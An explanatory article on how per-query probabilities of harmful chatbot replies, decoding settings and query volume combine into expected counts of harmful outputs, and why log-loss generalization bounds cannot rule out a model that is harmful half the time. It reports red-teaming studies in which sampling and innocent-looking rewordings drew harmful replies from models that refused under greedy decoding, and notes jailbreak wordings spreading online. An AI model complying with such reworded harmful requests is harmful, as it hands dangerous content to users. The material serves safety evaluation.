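# How query volume and decoding settings turn tiny per-sample probabilities into real harmful outputs

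## What does it mean for a model to have a small probability of a harmful output?

A large language model is a program that takes any text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies one piece at a time, picking each piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Developers train these models further to decline dangerous requests, which makes harmful replies rare but usually not impossible.

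The difference between a rare harmful output and an impossible one hardly matters on a test of a few hundred questions, but it matters much more in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

A harmful output is any reply of a kind that someone has declared unwanted, such as working instructions for a poison or abuse aimed at the user. "The model has a small probability of a harmful output" can mean at least three things: the probability of one exact harmful text, the probability of any harmful reply to one query, or the average probability of a harmful reply across all queries. These probabilities can differ by a hundred orders of magnitude or more.

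### From logits to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

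probability of token *i* = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

where z_i is the logit of token *i* and V is the size of the vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the text, and drawing it completes the reply.

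The probability of a whole reply (a completion, in the field's vocabulary) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels, and the chatbot should never give away an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is. The reply "The butler" takes three tokens: "The", "butler" and the end-of-text token. Most replies open differently ("I'd rather not spoil it"), so "The" has a probability of only 0.002 as the first token. After "The", the token "butler" has a probability of 0.001. After "The butler", the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.5, since the sentence might also go on. So the reply has a probability of

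0.002 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length even when each token is close to certain. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which each token has a probability of 0.9. The whole passage has a probability of about 0.005.

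All of this describes plain sampling. Operators often alter the probabilities before the draw, and the rules by which they do so are the decoding settings. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides cover the usual ones:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so there is no randomness left.
- Temperature (T) divides every logit by T before the softmax; a value above 1 flattens the distribution and a value below 1 sharpens it.
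- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value.

Every probability below depends on both the model and its decoding settings.

### Log loss

Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so people add logarithms instead. The natural logarithms of the three factors in "The butler" are −6.215, −6.908 and −0.693, which add up to −13.816, the logarithm of one in a million. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by three gives an average of 4.605 nats per token, the nat being the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms are measured in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same average is 6.64 bits per token.

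Log loss is this average computed over real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all positions. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a log loss of zero. The first and largest stage of training trains the model to lower this number, and developers track it on text they have held back from training.

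If the tokens in a text of n tokens have an average negative log-probability of L nats, the probability of the whole text is e^(−nL). At one nat per token, a particular 500-token text has a probability of about 10^-217.

### The probability of one exact text

An ordinary polite reply can have a probability of around 10^-217, because the model could have worded it differently at many points. The exact text of almost any long chatbot reply is extremely unlikely before the model generates it, so a tiny probability doesn't by itself mean that a reply is unusual.

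How unlikely an output is depends on how many real alternatives the model has at each step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this for Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. Formally, it is the exponential of the average entropy per token. For long replies, the paper estimated it from the negative log-probabilities of the model's own samples, whereas log loss is an average over text from elsewhere. Alignment tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, divided the branching factor by two to five overall. At the start of a reply the drop was sometimes much larger, from about 12 to 1.2.

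If the branching factor were 2 throughout, a typical 500-token reply would have a probability near 10^-151. If it were 1.2, the probability would be near 10^-40. Exact long replies often have probabilities below 10^-100, but for a 500-token reply this requires a branching factor above about 1.6. Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens at each step, which somewhat lowers their branching factor estimates. These probabilities are for replies that a model typically gives, and a text that runs against its training would normally be even less likely.

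For judging danger, then, the probability of one exact text is close to useless. Nobody is safer because the harmful reply used a synonym.

### The probability of a whole class of replies

The useful quantity for a single query is the total probability of all the completions that count as harmful, however worded. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. They define it as the expected value of B over outputs sampled from the model, where B is a test that returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour in question and 0 otherwise.

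That sum can be far larger than any of its terms. In the detective novel example, a long reply that names the butler might have ten places where any of four words would do, which gives 4^10 wordings, a little over a million. If each wording has a probability of 10^-11, together they have a probability of about 10^-5. That is about ten times the probability of the bare reply "The butler", which is 10^-6. A test that looked only for the single most likely wording would miss most of the probability of a leak.

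In real cases, the probability is not spread so evenly across wordings. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured this for memorised text in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage of *The Great Gatsby* and computed a probability of 0.1431, about one in seven, that the model would continue it exactly as the novel does. Adding the probabilities of two near-identical continuations brought the total to 0.3579. One of these was the greedy continuation, so testing for the exact text with greedy decoding would have shown no match.

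With Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10^12 texts lie within two token substitutions of any given 50-token passage. Nearly all of these near-copies add almost no probability, since most substitutions produce nonsense. A memorised passage is also a special case, because training has concentrated the probability on one wording. When the model has to phrase a reply for itself, any single wording probably has a much smaller share. The same thing happens with single words, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found in *Surface Form Competition* when they used models to answer multiple-choice questions. "Computer" and "PC" split the probability of the same idea, so each looks less likely than the idea itself.

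Researchers still sometimes measure the probability of a single wording because it takes less compute. One pass of the model over a given text yields its exact probability, whereas estimating the probability of a class of outputs means sampling many replies and judging each one. Jones and colleagues used specific target sentences for most of their misuse experiments for this reason. They acknowledge that a target like "mix A and B" misses the equally correct "mix B and A". In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or more replies per query and searched them for a keyword.

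Whatever the method, someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge that scores a reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, the same model's elicitation probability for the same query would be at least as high, and possibly much higher.

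Their experiment also shows that small elicitation probabilities are common in practice. They took 313 plainly harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT, with none of the trick phrasings known as jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful reply to 1.0% of the requests under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful reply to 27.1% of them over 10,000 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. These are small open models, and the percentages may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. But a greedy test cannot distinguish a request with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand from a request with a probability of zero.

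### The average over all queries

An elicitation probability applies to a single query, but a deployed model receives a huge variety of queries, most of them unrelated to anything dangerous. The average harm rate, written p (not the p in top-p), measures how often harm occurs in use. It is the elicitation probability averaged over the queries the model actually receives.

A few queries can account for nearly all of a model's average harm rate. Suppose one query in a million has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and every other query has a probability of 10^-15. The average harm rate is then almost exactly 10^-9, and nearly all of it comes from the one-in-a-million queries. On a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate produces an average of 2.5 harmful outputs a day. Someone who tested a thousand typical queries would very probably see only queries with the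 10^-15 probability. Forecasts of rare behaviour try to exploit this concentration of harm in the worst queries.

The spread in that example is plausible. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the elicitation probability of each. For Phi-4, a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated probability of 5 × 10^-12. One rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, reached 1.5 × 10^-3, about three hundred million times higher. The exact ratio is unreliable, because this rewording was the worst of the 25 and 5 × 10^-12 is too small to check by direct sampling. Still, two people who want the same thing but phrase it differently can have very different chances of getting it.

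The average harm rate therefore depends on both the model and what people ask it. The same model will have different rates behind a homework helper and behind an unrestricted interface, because different people ask it different things.

### Why a non-zero probability proves nothing by itself

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, whatever text precedes it, because the exponential function is always positive. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) relies on this in its proofs. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so under plain sampling every finite text that the vocabulary can spell, including every harmful one, has a positive probability as a reply to any query. Mathematicians call this property full support.

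Every softmax model, however safe, gives every text a nonzero probability, even the complete works of Shakespeare in reply to a question about the weather. Whether a model is likely to produce a given harm therefore depends on how large the probability is, not on whether it is above zero. If a class of harmful replies has an average harm rate of 10^-300, a service answering 2.5 billion messages a day for a billion years would expect about 10^-279 of them, which for practical purposes means never.

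Much larger probabilities can also be too small for an output to appear in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took recent books that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen in training and computed the probability that the model would continue each passage with the book's exact next 50 tokens. After they removed quotations from older works, the most likely passage in each book had a probability between 10^-27 and 10^-21. At 10^-21, a 95% chance of seeing the passage once takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or more than three billion years at 2.5 billion attempts a day. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to drop the comparison with a monkey at a typewriter and ask how many tries a model needs to produce a string, rather than whether it *can*. Their figures are for exact passages, so they don't put an upper limit on the probability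 of a paraphrase.

Full support, meaning that every text has a nonzero probability, can also fail in practice. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes top-k sampling with k = 40, which sets the probability of every token outside the 40 most likely to zero at each step and rescales the rest. This makes many texts impossible, but a class of harmful outputs has probability zero only if every wording in it contains at least one excluded token.

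A measured probability of zero does not show that the true probability is zero. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.0 that one request would elicit a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B, presumably because none of the sampled replies counted as harmful. Their estimate for a rewording of the same request was 0.14.

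## How small a harm rate can a bound on log loss rule out?

Even if sampling cannot show that the probability of a harmful output is zero, a mathematical proof might show that it is small. Theorists have proved generalization bounds for large language models, which limit a model's log loss on text outside its training data. These bounds would help with safety if models that produce harmful text always had noticeably higher log loss than models that don't.

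A model that writes harmful text half the time can match a harmless model's log loss to within 0.0014 nats per token. The bounds below leave gaps of roughly one to two nats, so they can't rule out such a model.

### A guarantee for Llama 2

Log loss on training text understates the loss on new text, because a large model can memorise part of what it was trained on. A generalization bound corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of training text. A model that takes few bits to write down cannot memorise much, so if it predicts a very large text well, it must have learned real regularities.

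Earlier bounds for language models treated whole documents as the data points. They gave useful results only for versions of GPT-2 so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, of which there are far more. Tokens in the same document depend on each other, so the textbook theorem for independent data doesn't apply. Azuma's inequality does, because it needs only that each token's deviation from its expected loss averages zero given the text before it. The result holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

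expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m )

- The expected loss keeps every context in the training text as it is, redraws the next token from the true distribution of language, and averages the model's log loss over all positions.
- The training loss is the model's log loss on the training text itself.
- m is the number of tokens. For the Llama models this was 1.2 trillion, the size of a public training set called Amber.
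- P(h) is a prior probability for the model h, fixed before looking at the data. Shorter descriptions get higher priors, so ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the model's compressed size in bits times 0.693.
- δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, here 5%.
- Δ is the typical range of the loss on a single token.

The last term requires a bounded loss, but log loss has no upper limit because a model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, giving the uniform part a weight α. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, where V is the vocabulary size, and the range of the log loss is log2(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits.

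Rough arithmetic shows how large the penalty is. Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters, which at two bits each come to 14 billion bits, or about 9.7 billion nats. Dividing by 2 × 1.2 trillion and taking the square root gives 0.064. If α is 0.1, the range is about 18 bits, so the penalty is about 1.2 bits per token. The published bounds, in bits per token, are these:

| Llama 2, compressed to 2 bits per parameter | Base model | Chat model |
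|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.28 | 4.54 |
| 13B | 4.52 | 4.77 |
| 70B | 6.14 | 6.40 |

(Another table in the paper gives 6.39 for the 70B base model, which appears to be the chat model's figure.) Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 14.97 bits, so any bound above that is worthless. These bounds are well below that, which was an achievement for models of this size. The bound gets worse as the models grow, because ten times as many parameters make the penalty about three times as large, and the improvement in training loss is too small to offset this.

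The guarantee for Llama 2 covers contexts that occurred in the training text, with only the next token redrawn, whereas almost every conversation with a chatbot is a new context. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the next token is often hard to guess even in a familiar context, so a good bound still requires generalization. They also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

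The guarantee also applies to the compressed and smoothed model, which nobody deploys. With α at 0.1, one token in ten would come from the uniform distribution, so a 500-token reply would contain about fifty random tokens. The theorem also concerns predicting the next token of existing text. The chat versions have worse bounds than the base versions at every size, even though they are the ones trained to avoid harmful outputs.

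### Later bounds

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, improved the main term of the penalty. In the earlier bound it grows with the square root of the model's size per training token. By taking account of how much the loss actually varies from token to token, they made it grow in direct proportion to that quantity, which is better when the quantity is well below 1. Their bound is

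expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

where C is the compressed size of the model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and Σ measures the variation in the loss. The √(2C) term is the price of smoothing, and the quantization gap is the loss added by storing the parameters with fewer bits.

They illustrate the formula with a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and twenty training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. C is then about 1/9, and the four added terms come to about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10 nats, or 1.8 nats per token in total, on top of a training loss of around 2. Their experiments instead used four bits per parameter on the Pythia family of open models, and the C ln V and smoothing terms again made up most of the gap.

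A ceiling of 3.8 nats is about 5.5 bits, which is higher than the 4.28 bits for Llama 2 7B. The two can't be compared directly, because Amber has about 170 tokens for every parameter of Llama 2 7B, and more text per parameter always makes the penalty smaller.

More recent work doesn't provide a smaller number. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) prove how quickly the excess loss falls as the number and length of the training documents grow. They don't specify the constants, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for any particular model, and it covers only the last token of each document. They also assume a simplified distribution of text in which the scores behind the token probabilities stay within fixed limits. As they note, most possible tokens have a negligible probability at any given point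 in real text. Their assumption excludes this, but a theory of rare outputs would have to account for it.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) bounds a margin loss rather than log loss. This margin loss stops decreasing once the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up is wide enough. The harmful continuations considered here usually start with tokens ranked far below those two.

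### A model that is harmful half the time

If one of these bounds held for the deployed model in every context, we could use a short calculation about whole texts to find the harm rate it would rule out.

Let P be the distribution of real texts and Q the model's distribution. Suppose P gives the harmful class zero probability, while Q gives it a total probability of ε. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q is from P by averaging ln[P(text)/Q(text)] over real texts. It equals the model's log loss per text minus the entropy of real text, which is the lowest loss any model could achieve.

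Now delete the harmful texts from the model. The remaining probabilities add up to 1 − ε, and dividing each of them by 1 − ε makes them add up to 1 again. Call the cleaned-up model Q′. For every real text, Q(text) = (1 − ε) × Q′(text). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

divergence of Q = divergence of Q′ − ln(1 − ε).

A divergence is never negative, so Q's divergence is at least −ln(1 − ε). If the model is otherwise perfect, it is exactly that.

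Conversely, any good model G can be combined with any source of harmful text H to make a model that writes from H with probability ε and from G the rest of the time. This mixture gives each real text a probability of at least (1 − ε) × G(text), so its log loss exceeds G's by at most −ln(1 − ε) nats per text, whatever H contains. The mixture is itself a language model, since next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts.

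The cost is per text, and a bound on log loss is per token, so a long text spreads the cost thinly. For texts of 500 tokens:

| Share of texts that are harmful (ε) | Maximum cost per text (nats) | Cost per token (nats) | How many times larger a 1.8-nat gap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.0092 | 195 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0014 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00002 | 90,000 |
| one in a million | 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-9 | 900 million |
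| one in a billion | 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-12 | 900 billion |

The resolution of a bound is the smallest average harm rate ε it could rule out. If a bound guarantees a divergence of at most B nats per text, then ε can be at most 1 − e^(−B). A gap of 1.8 nats per token over 500 tokens gives B = 900, and e^(−900) is about 10^-391. The bound therefore rules out only models whose *harmless* share is below 10^-391. For Llama 2 7B, the penalty of 1.2 bits is about 0.8 nats, which gives B = 400 and makes no practical difference.

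This reading of the bounds is generous because it assumes that the training loss is as low as the entropy of the text. A higher training loss leaves more room for harmful text. Measuring log loss on fresh text wouldn't help either, because nobody knows the entropy of natural text to anywhere near the required precision. A measured loss of 2.0014 nats could come from a perfect model of slightly less predictable text or from a model that is harmful half the time.

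To rule out a harm rate of one in a billion, a bound would have to determine the excess loss to within 2 × 10^-12 nats per token. Finzi and colleagues derive a version of their bound whose gap shrinks as the training set grows, roughly in proportion to D^(−0.185), where D is the number of training tokens. At that rate, reducing the gap from 1.8 to 2 × 10^-12 would take about 10^65 times as much text. They speculate that a better treatment of smoothing could double the exponent, in which case 10^32 times as much text would be enough.

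Assuming that real text contains no harmful examples also makes a bound on log loss seem more useful than it is. Training sets taken from the web contain plenty of abuse. If a share h of real texts is harmful, the model with the lowest possible log loss produces harmful text at exactly the rate h, and a model that never does so has a higher log loss. Log loss also need not rise much when a model produces harmful text more often than h. If one real text in a thousand is harmful, the increase for a model that raises this to one in a hundred can be as little as 0.0067 nats per text. This is less than in the table because some of the harmful texts now occur in real data.

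### Why the harmful half costs so little

Log loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. The model predicts the fifth token of a real sentence from the first four. It then predicts the sixth from the real first five, whatever it predicted for the fifth, so it never continues from its own output.

Under this arrangement, the two components of the half-harmful mixture have equal weight before the first token. If G predicts ordinary text better than H by 3 nats per token, each real token multiplies the odds in favour of G by e^3, or about 20. After five tokens, the odds are more than three million to one, and H has almost no influence on the predictions. The mixture incurs nearly all of its 0.69 nats of extra loss in the first few tokens and matches G for the remaining 495 or so.

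When the same mixture generates text, its first tokens come from H half the time. The odds then move towards H as quickly as they otherwise move towards G, and nothing moves them back, so the model keeps writing harmful text to the end.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) applied this argument to image-generating models in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, crediting it to van den Oord and Dambre. They mixed 1% of an excellent model with 99% white noise. Although 99% of the mixture's samples are noise, its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per image lower than the excellent model's. That is small compared with the differences between competing models, which can reach thousands of nats even on 32-by-32-pixel images.

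Conversely, Theis and colleagues pointed out that mixing a poor model with 99% memorised training images gives samples that look perfect, and the log-likelihood again falls by no more than 4.61 nats. So neither a good nor a poor log loss is evidence of output quality.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how far the average of any bounded quantity can differ between real text and a model's text. For a quantity that is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for all others, the difference in harm rates is at most √(2 × divergence). A divergence of 900 nats gives a limit of 42, which rules out nothing because two harm rates can never differ by more than 1. The bound guarantees a difference of at most one in a billion only if the divergence is at most 5 × 10^-19 nats per text.

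Their worst-case example also shows that the harmful component can take over partway through a text. The model begins by writing perfectly, but at each word it has a probability of 1/T of switching permanently to random words, where T is the length of the text. This adds about one nat to the total log loss on a real text. With T = 500, that is 0.002 nats per word, but about 63% of the texts the model writes will collapse into gibberish before the end. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) still uses this result to justify correcting models while they generate.

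Ordinary training quite likely wouldn't produce a model as contrived as one that flips a coin and then writes poison recipes. The mixture only shows which models a bound fails to exclude, regardless of how likely training is to produce them. But if we trust a model because training doesn't usually produce such harmful models, our trust rests on that belief about training, and the theorem adds no support for it.

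There is also evidence that real models' outputs drift away from what their log loss would suggest. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2's effective number of plausible next words was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on text it had generated itself. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison on newer models with up to 72 billion parameters. For stories and encyclopaedia articles, the output still became more random as the text went on, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. From the trend they fitted, they calculated that cutting the error tenfold could take ten billion times as much training data, though the error fell faster for computer code.

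They suggest that a model occasionally picks a token it saw only about once in training, and that this unfamiliar token derails the text that follows. This evidence concerns incoherence in base models under plain sampling, and incoherent text is usually harmless. But it does show that the difference between predicting real text and generating new text shows up in practice.

### Testing the behaviour directly

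A much cruder method does better. Draw m replies from the deployed model, have a judge read all of them, and suppose that none is harmful. If the average harm rate is p and the replies are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^m. At 95% confidence, the test rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline case is

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so m × ln(1 − p) = −3.00.

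For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/m.

Five harmless replies in a row are enough to reject the model that gives harmful replies half the time, because the chance of that model producing them is 1/32, or about 3%. None of the bounds above can reject it, even with a trillion tokens of training text.

If the test finds no harmful outputs in a million replies, it shows only that p is below three in a million, which still allows up to 7,500 harmful outputs a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would require 7.5 billion replies with no harmful outputs, which means judging every reply the service sends for three days.

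These figures assume that the test queries are a random sample of what users ask, that the decoding settings are the ones in use, and that the judge catches every harmful reply. If the judge catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/m. A single harmful reply among the m raises the limit from 3/m to about 4.7/m. Some estimators can estimate rates below 1/m by using more information than a count of harmful replies, but they require further assumptions.

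### What log-loss bounds were for

Lotfi and colleagues and Finzi and colleagues wanted to explain why enormous models don't simply memorise their training text, and log loss is the right thing to bound for that purpose. They never offered their bounds as safety guarantees. Finzi and colleagues even remark that it may be more relevant to bound how far the quality of a model's own text falls short of natural text. Their theorems still hold, but the mixture argument shows that "this model rarely does harm" doesn't follow from "this model provably generalizes", an inference a reader could easily make without noticing.

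A stronger reply is Theis and colleagues' observation that a mixture with a terrible component can still work well in applications, because real input quickly identifies the good component. A chatbot always starts from real input, the user's message. If the harmful component would never have produced that message, conditioning on the message reduces that component's weight to nearly zero. The crude model that flips a coin before every document might therefore be harmless as a chatbot.

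That protects the user from the crude mixture, but not from a slightly different one in which the model reads each query normally and flips the coin only when it starts to reply. The query then provides no evidence against the harmful component, because both components treat queries identically. The increase in log loss is again at most −ln(1 − ε), this time for each reply, so even a coin that comes up harmful half the time adds at most 0.69 nats per reply.

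Harm raises the average log loss even less if it is confined to a few kinds of query. Suppose that one training text in a million contains a dangerous request and that the real reply is always a refusal. A model that complies 99% of the time incurs an extra loss of 4.61 nats on each of those texts and none on the others. At 500 tokens per text, this averages about 10^-8 nats per token over the whole training set. Harm in deployment is probably concentrated like this, and an average over ordinary text is least sensitive to such harm.

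Training a model to refuse such requests can raise its log loss. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a kind of alignment tuning, raised log loss on human text. The bounds from Lotfi and colleagues fit this finding. Their bound is 4.54 bits for the 7B chat model and 4.28 for the base model, so someone choosing by log loss alone would pick the base model.

A more promising idea is to keep the theorem but replace log loss with the probability of a harmful reply. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bound works for any loss with a limited range, and this probability lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no smoothing. Suppose someone trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion independent queries, a judge checked every reply, and none was harmful. The penalty for a two-bit version of the model would still be 0.064, so the theorem would guarantee only that the harm rate is at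 most 6.4%.

The penalty is this large because the model was trained and graded on the same queries, so the theorem has to allow for a model that merely memorised the right answers. A test on fresh queries needs no such allowance. If the model gave harmless replies to 1.2 trillion of those, the 3/m rule would put the limit at 2.5 × 10^-12.

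## How many harmful outputs follow from a given rate and query volume?

Bounds on log loss barely constrain the average harm rate p. Multiplying an estimate of p from another source by the query volume N gives the number of harmful outputs. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of one in a million gives 2,500 harmful outputs a day, and a rate of one in a billion gives about 900 a year.

### How many messages ChatGPT receives

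The best public figure for N comes from OpenAI's study of its own records, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It reports that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or 2.57 billion a day. For one week in late June, it gives an exact daily average of 2.627 billion, up from 451 million a year earlier. OpenAI also told Axios that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*.

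Chatterji and colleagues counted only consumer plans, so their figure leaves out business and university accounts. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports that OpenAI put daily messages above 3 billion in August 2025. OpenAI gave that number alongside a user count that includes business and university accounts, which may explain most of the difference between the two figures.

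OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a message count since then, though it has published user numbers. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. If each sends about 26 messages a week, the average in July 2025, the estimated total is roughly 4.4 billion a day. Scaling up from 3 billion a day instead gives an estimate of 5.1 billion.

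The true number could be higher, because people tend to use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. But that compares users with their own first month, and new users keep joining, so it doesn't show that the average user sends more messages than in 2025.

Other chatbots add to the total. Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users or more, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, but these monthly counts are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count.

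A figure of 2.5 billion a day is therefore low for late 2026, perhaps by a factor of two. Doubling N would double every expected count below, but estimates of p are usually uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

### From a rate to a count

The expected number of harmful outputs is N × p. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all N of them are harmless is (1 − p)^N, which gives

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

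This is the same small-p approximation that gives the 3/m rule for clean tests. With N at 2.5 billion a day, or about 912 billion a year, the results are:

| Average harm rate (p) | Expected per day | Expected per year | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 250,000 | 91 million | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-5 | 25,000 | 9.1 million | ~100% | ~100% |
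| 10^-6 | 2,500 | 912,500 | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-7 | 250 | 91,250 | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-8 | 25 | 9,125 | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-9 | 2.5 | 912 | 92% | ~100% |
| 10^-10 | 0.25 | 91 | 22% | ~100% |
| 10^-11 | 0.025 | 9.1 | 2.5% | 99.99% |
| 10^-12 | 0.0025 | 0.91 | 0.25% | 60% |

If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs per day is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%, so about 37% of days would have none. Angell and colleagues confuse the two in a footnote on this example. They write that the chance of at least one is approximately Np, the number of queries times the probability per query, which equals 1. Np is a good approximation to that chance only when Np is well below 1. Their general point still holds, because the chance rises to 99.9% over a week.

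When harmful outputs are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. At a rate of one in a billion, the yearly count would average about 912 with a standard deviation of about 30, so it would change little from year to year. The daily count would vary much more relative to its mean of about 2.5. About 8% of days would have no harmful outputs, and about 11% would have five or more.

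If one in a million responses were harmful, ChatGPT would have produced a harmful output every 35 seconds in mid-2025, even though most users would never see one. The average user sent about 1,300 messages a year, which gives each person roughly a one-in-770 annual chance of receiving a harmful output.

### When outputs are not independent

If each of N outputs has probability p of being harmful, the expected number of harmful outputs is N × p, even if the outputs aren't independent. The count is a sum of N terms, each equal to 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Each term has expected value p, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms are related.

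The chance of at least one harmful output, and the spread of the count, depend on whether outputs are harmful independently of one another. Suppose a service has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of receiving a faulty update. The update makes one output in a million harmful until engineers remove it at the end of the day, and on all other days every output is harmless. The average harm rate is one in a billion. In a second service, every output independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful. Both services average 2.5 harmful outputs a day and 912 a year.

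The steady service produces a harmful output on 92% of days. The service with the faulty updates produces none in 69% of years, so someone who monitored it for a year would probably conclude that its harm rate was zero. When it does produce harmful outputs, it produces about 2,500 in a single day.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends the same prompts to a model many times and uses the share of failures to project how many would occur in sustained use. The method treats each reply as an independent trial, which Broadwater calls a practical approximation because temporary problems in the serving system, among other things, could affect many replies at once. If they did, error margins that assume independence would be too narrow.

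Users can also make harmful outputs correlated. If someone finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals and posts it online, thousands of people may send it within days. Multiplying N by p still gives the right expected count if p is averaged over a period that includes such episodes, but a rate measured in a month without them would be too low.

Different models can also fail on the same queries. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that on each of the 15 worst questions in a medical set, between 53% and 97% of the 34 models tested made a high-risk error, and many chose the same wrong answer. These are common medical mistakes, not rare cases of compliance with dangerous requests, but a similar overlap in rare failures would make one model less effective at checking another. If two models each fail on one query in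 a thousand, both fail on one in a million when their failures are independent, but on one in a thousand when they fail on the same queries.

### When a few queries carry most of the risk

An average harm rate of one in a billion can come from very different mixtures of queries:

| How the risk is spread | Risky queries per day | Chance of harm when someone sends a risky query once | Chance after sending it 1,000 times |
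|---|---|---|---|
| Every query has a probability of 10^-9 | 2.5 billion | one in a billion | one in a million |
| One query in a million has a probability of 10^-3, the rest zero | 2,500 | one in a thousand | 63% |
| One query in a billion always gets a harmful reply, the rest never | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

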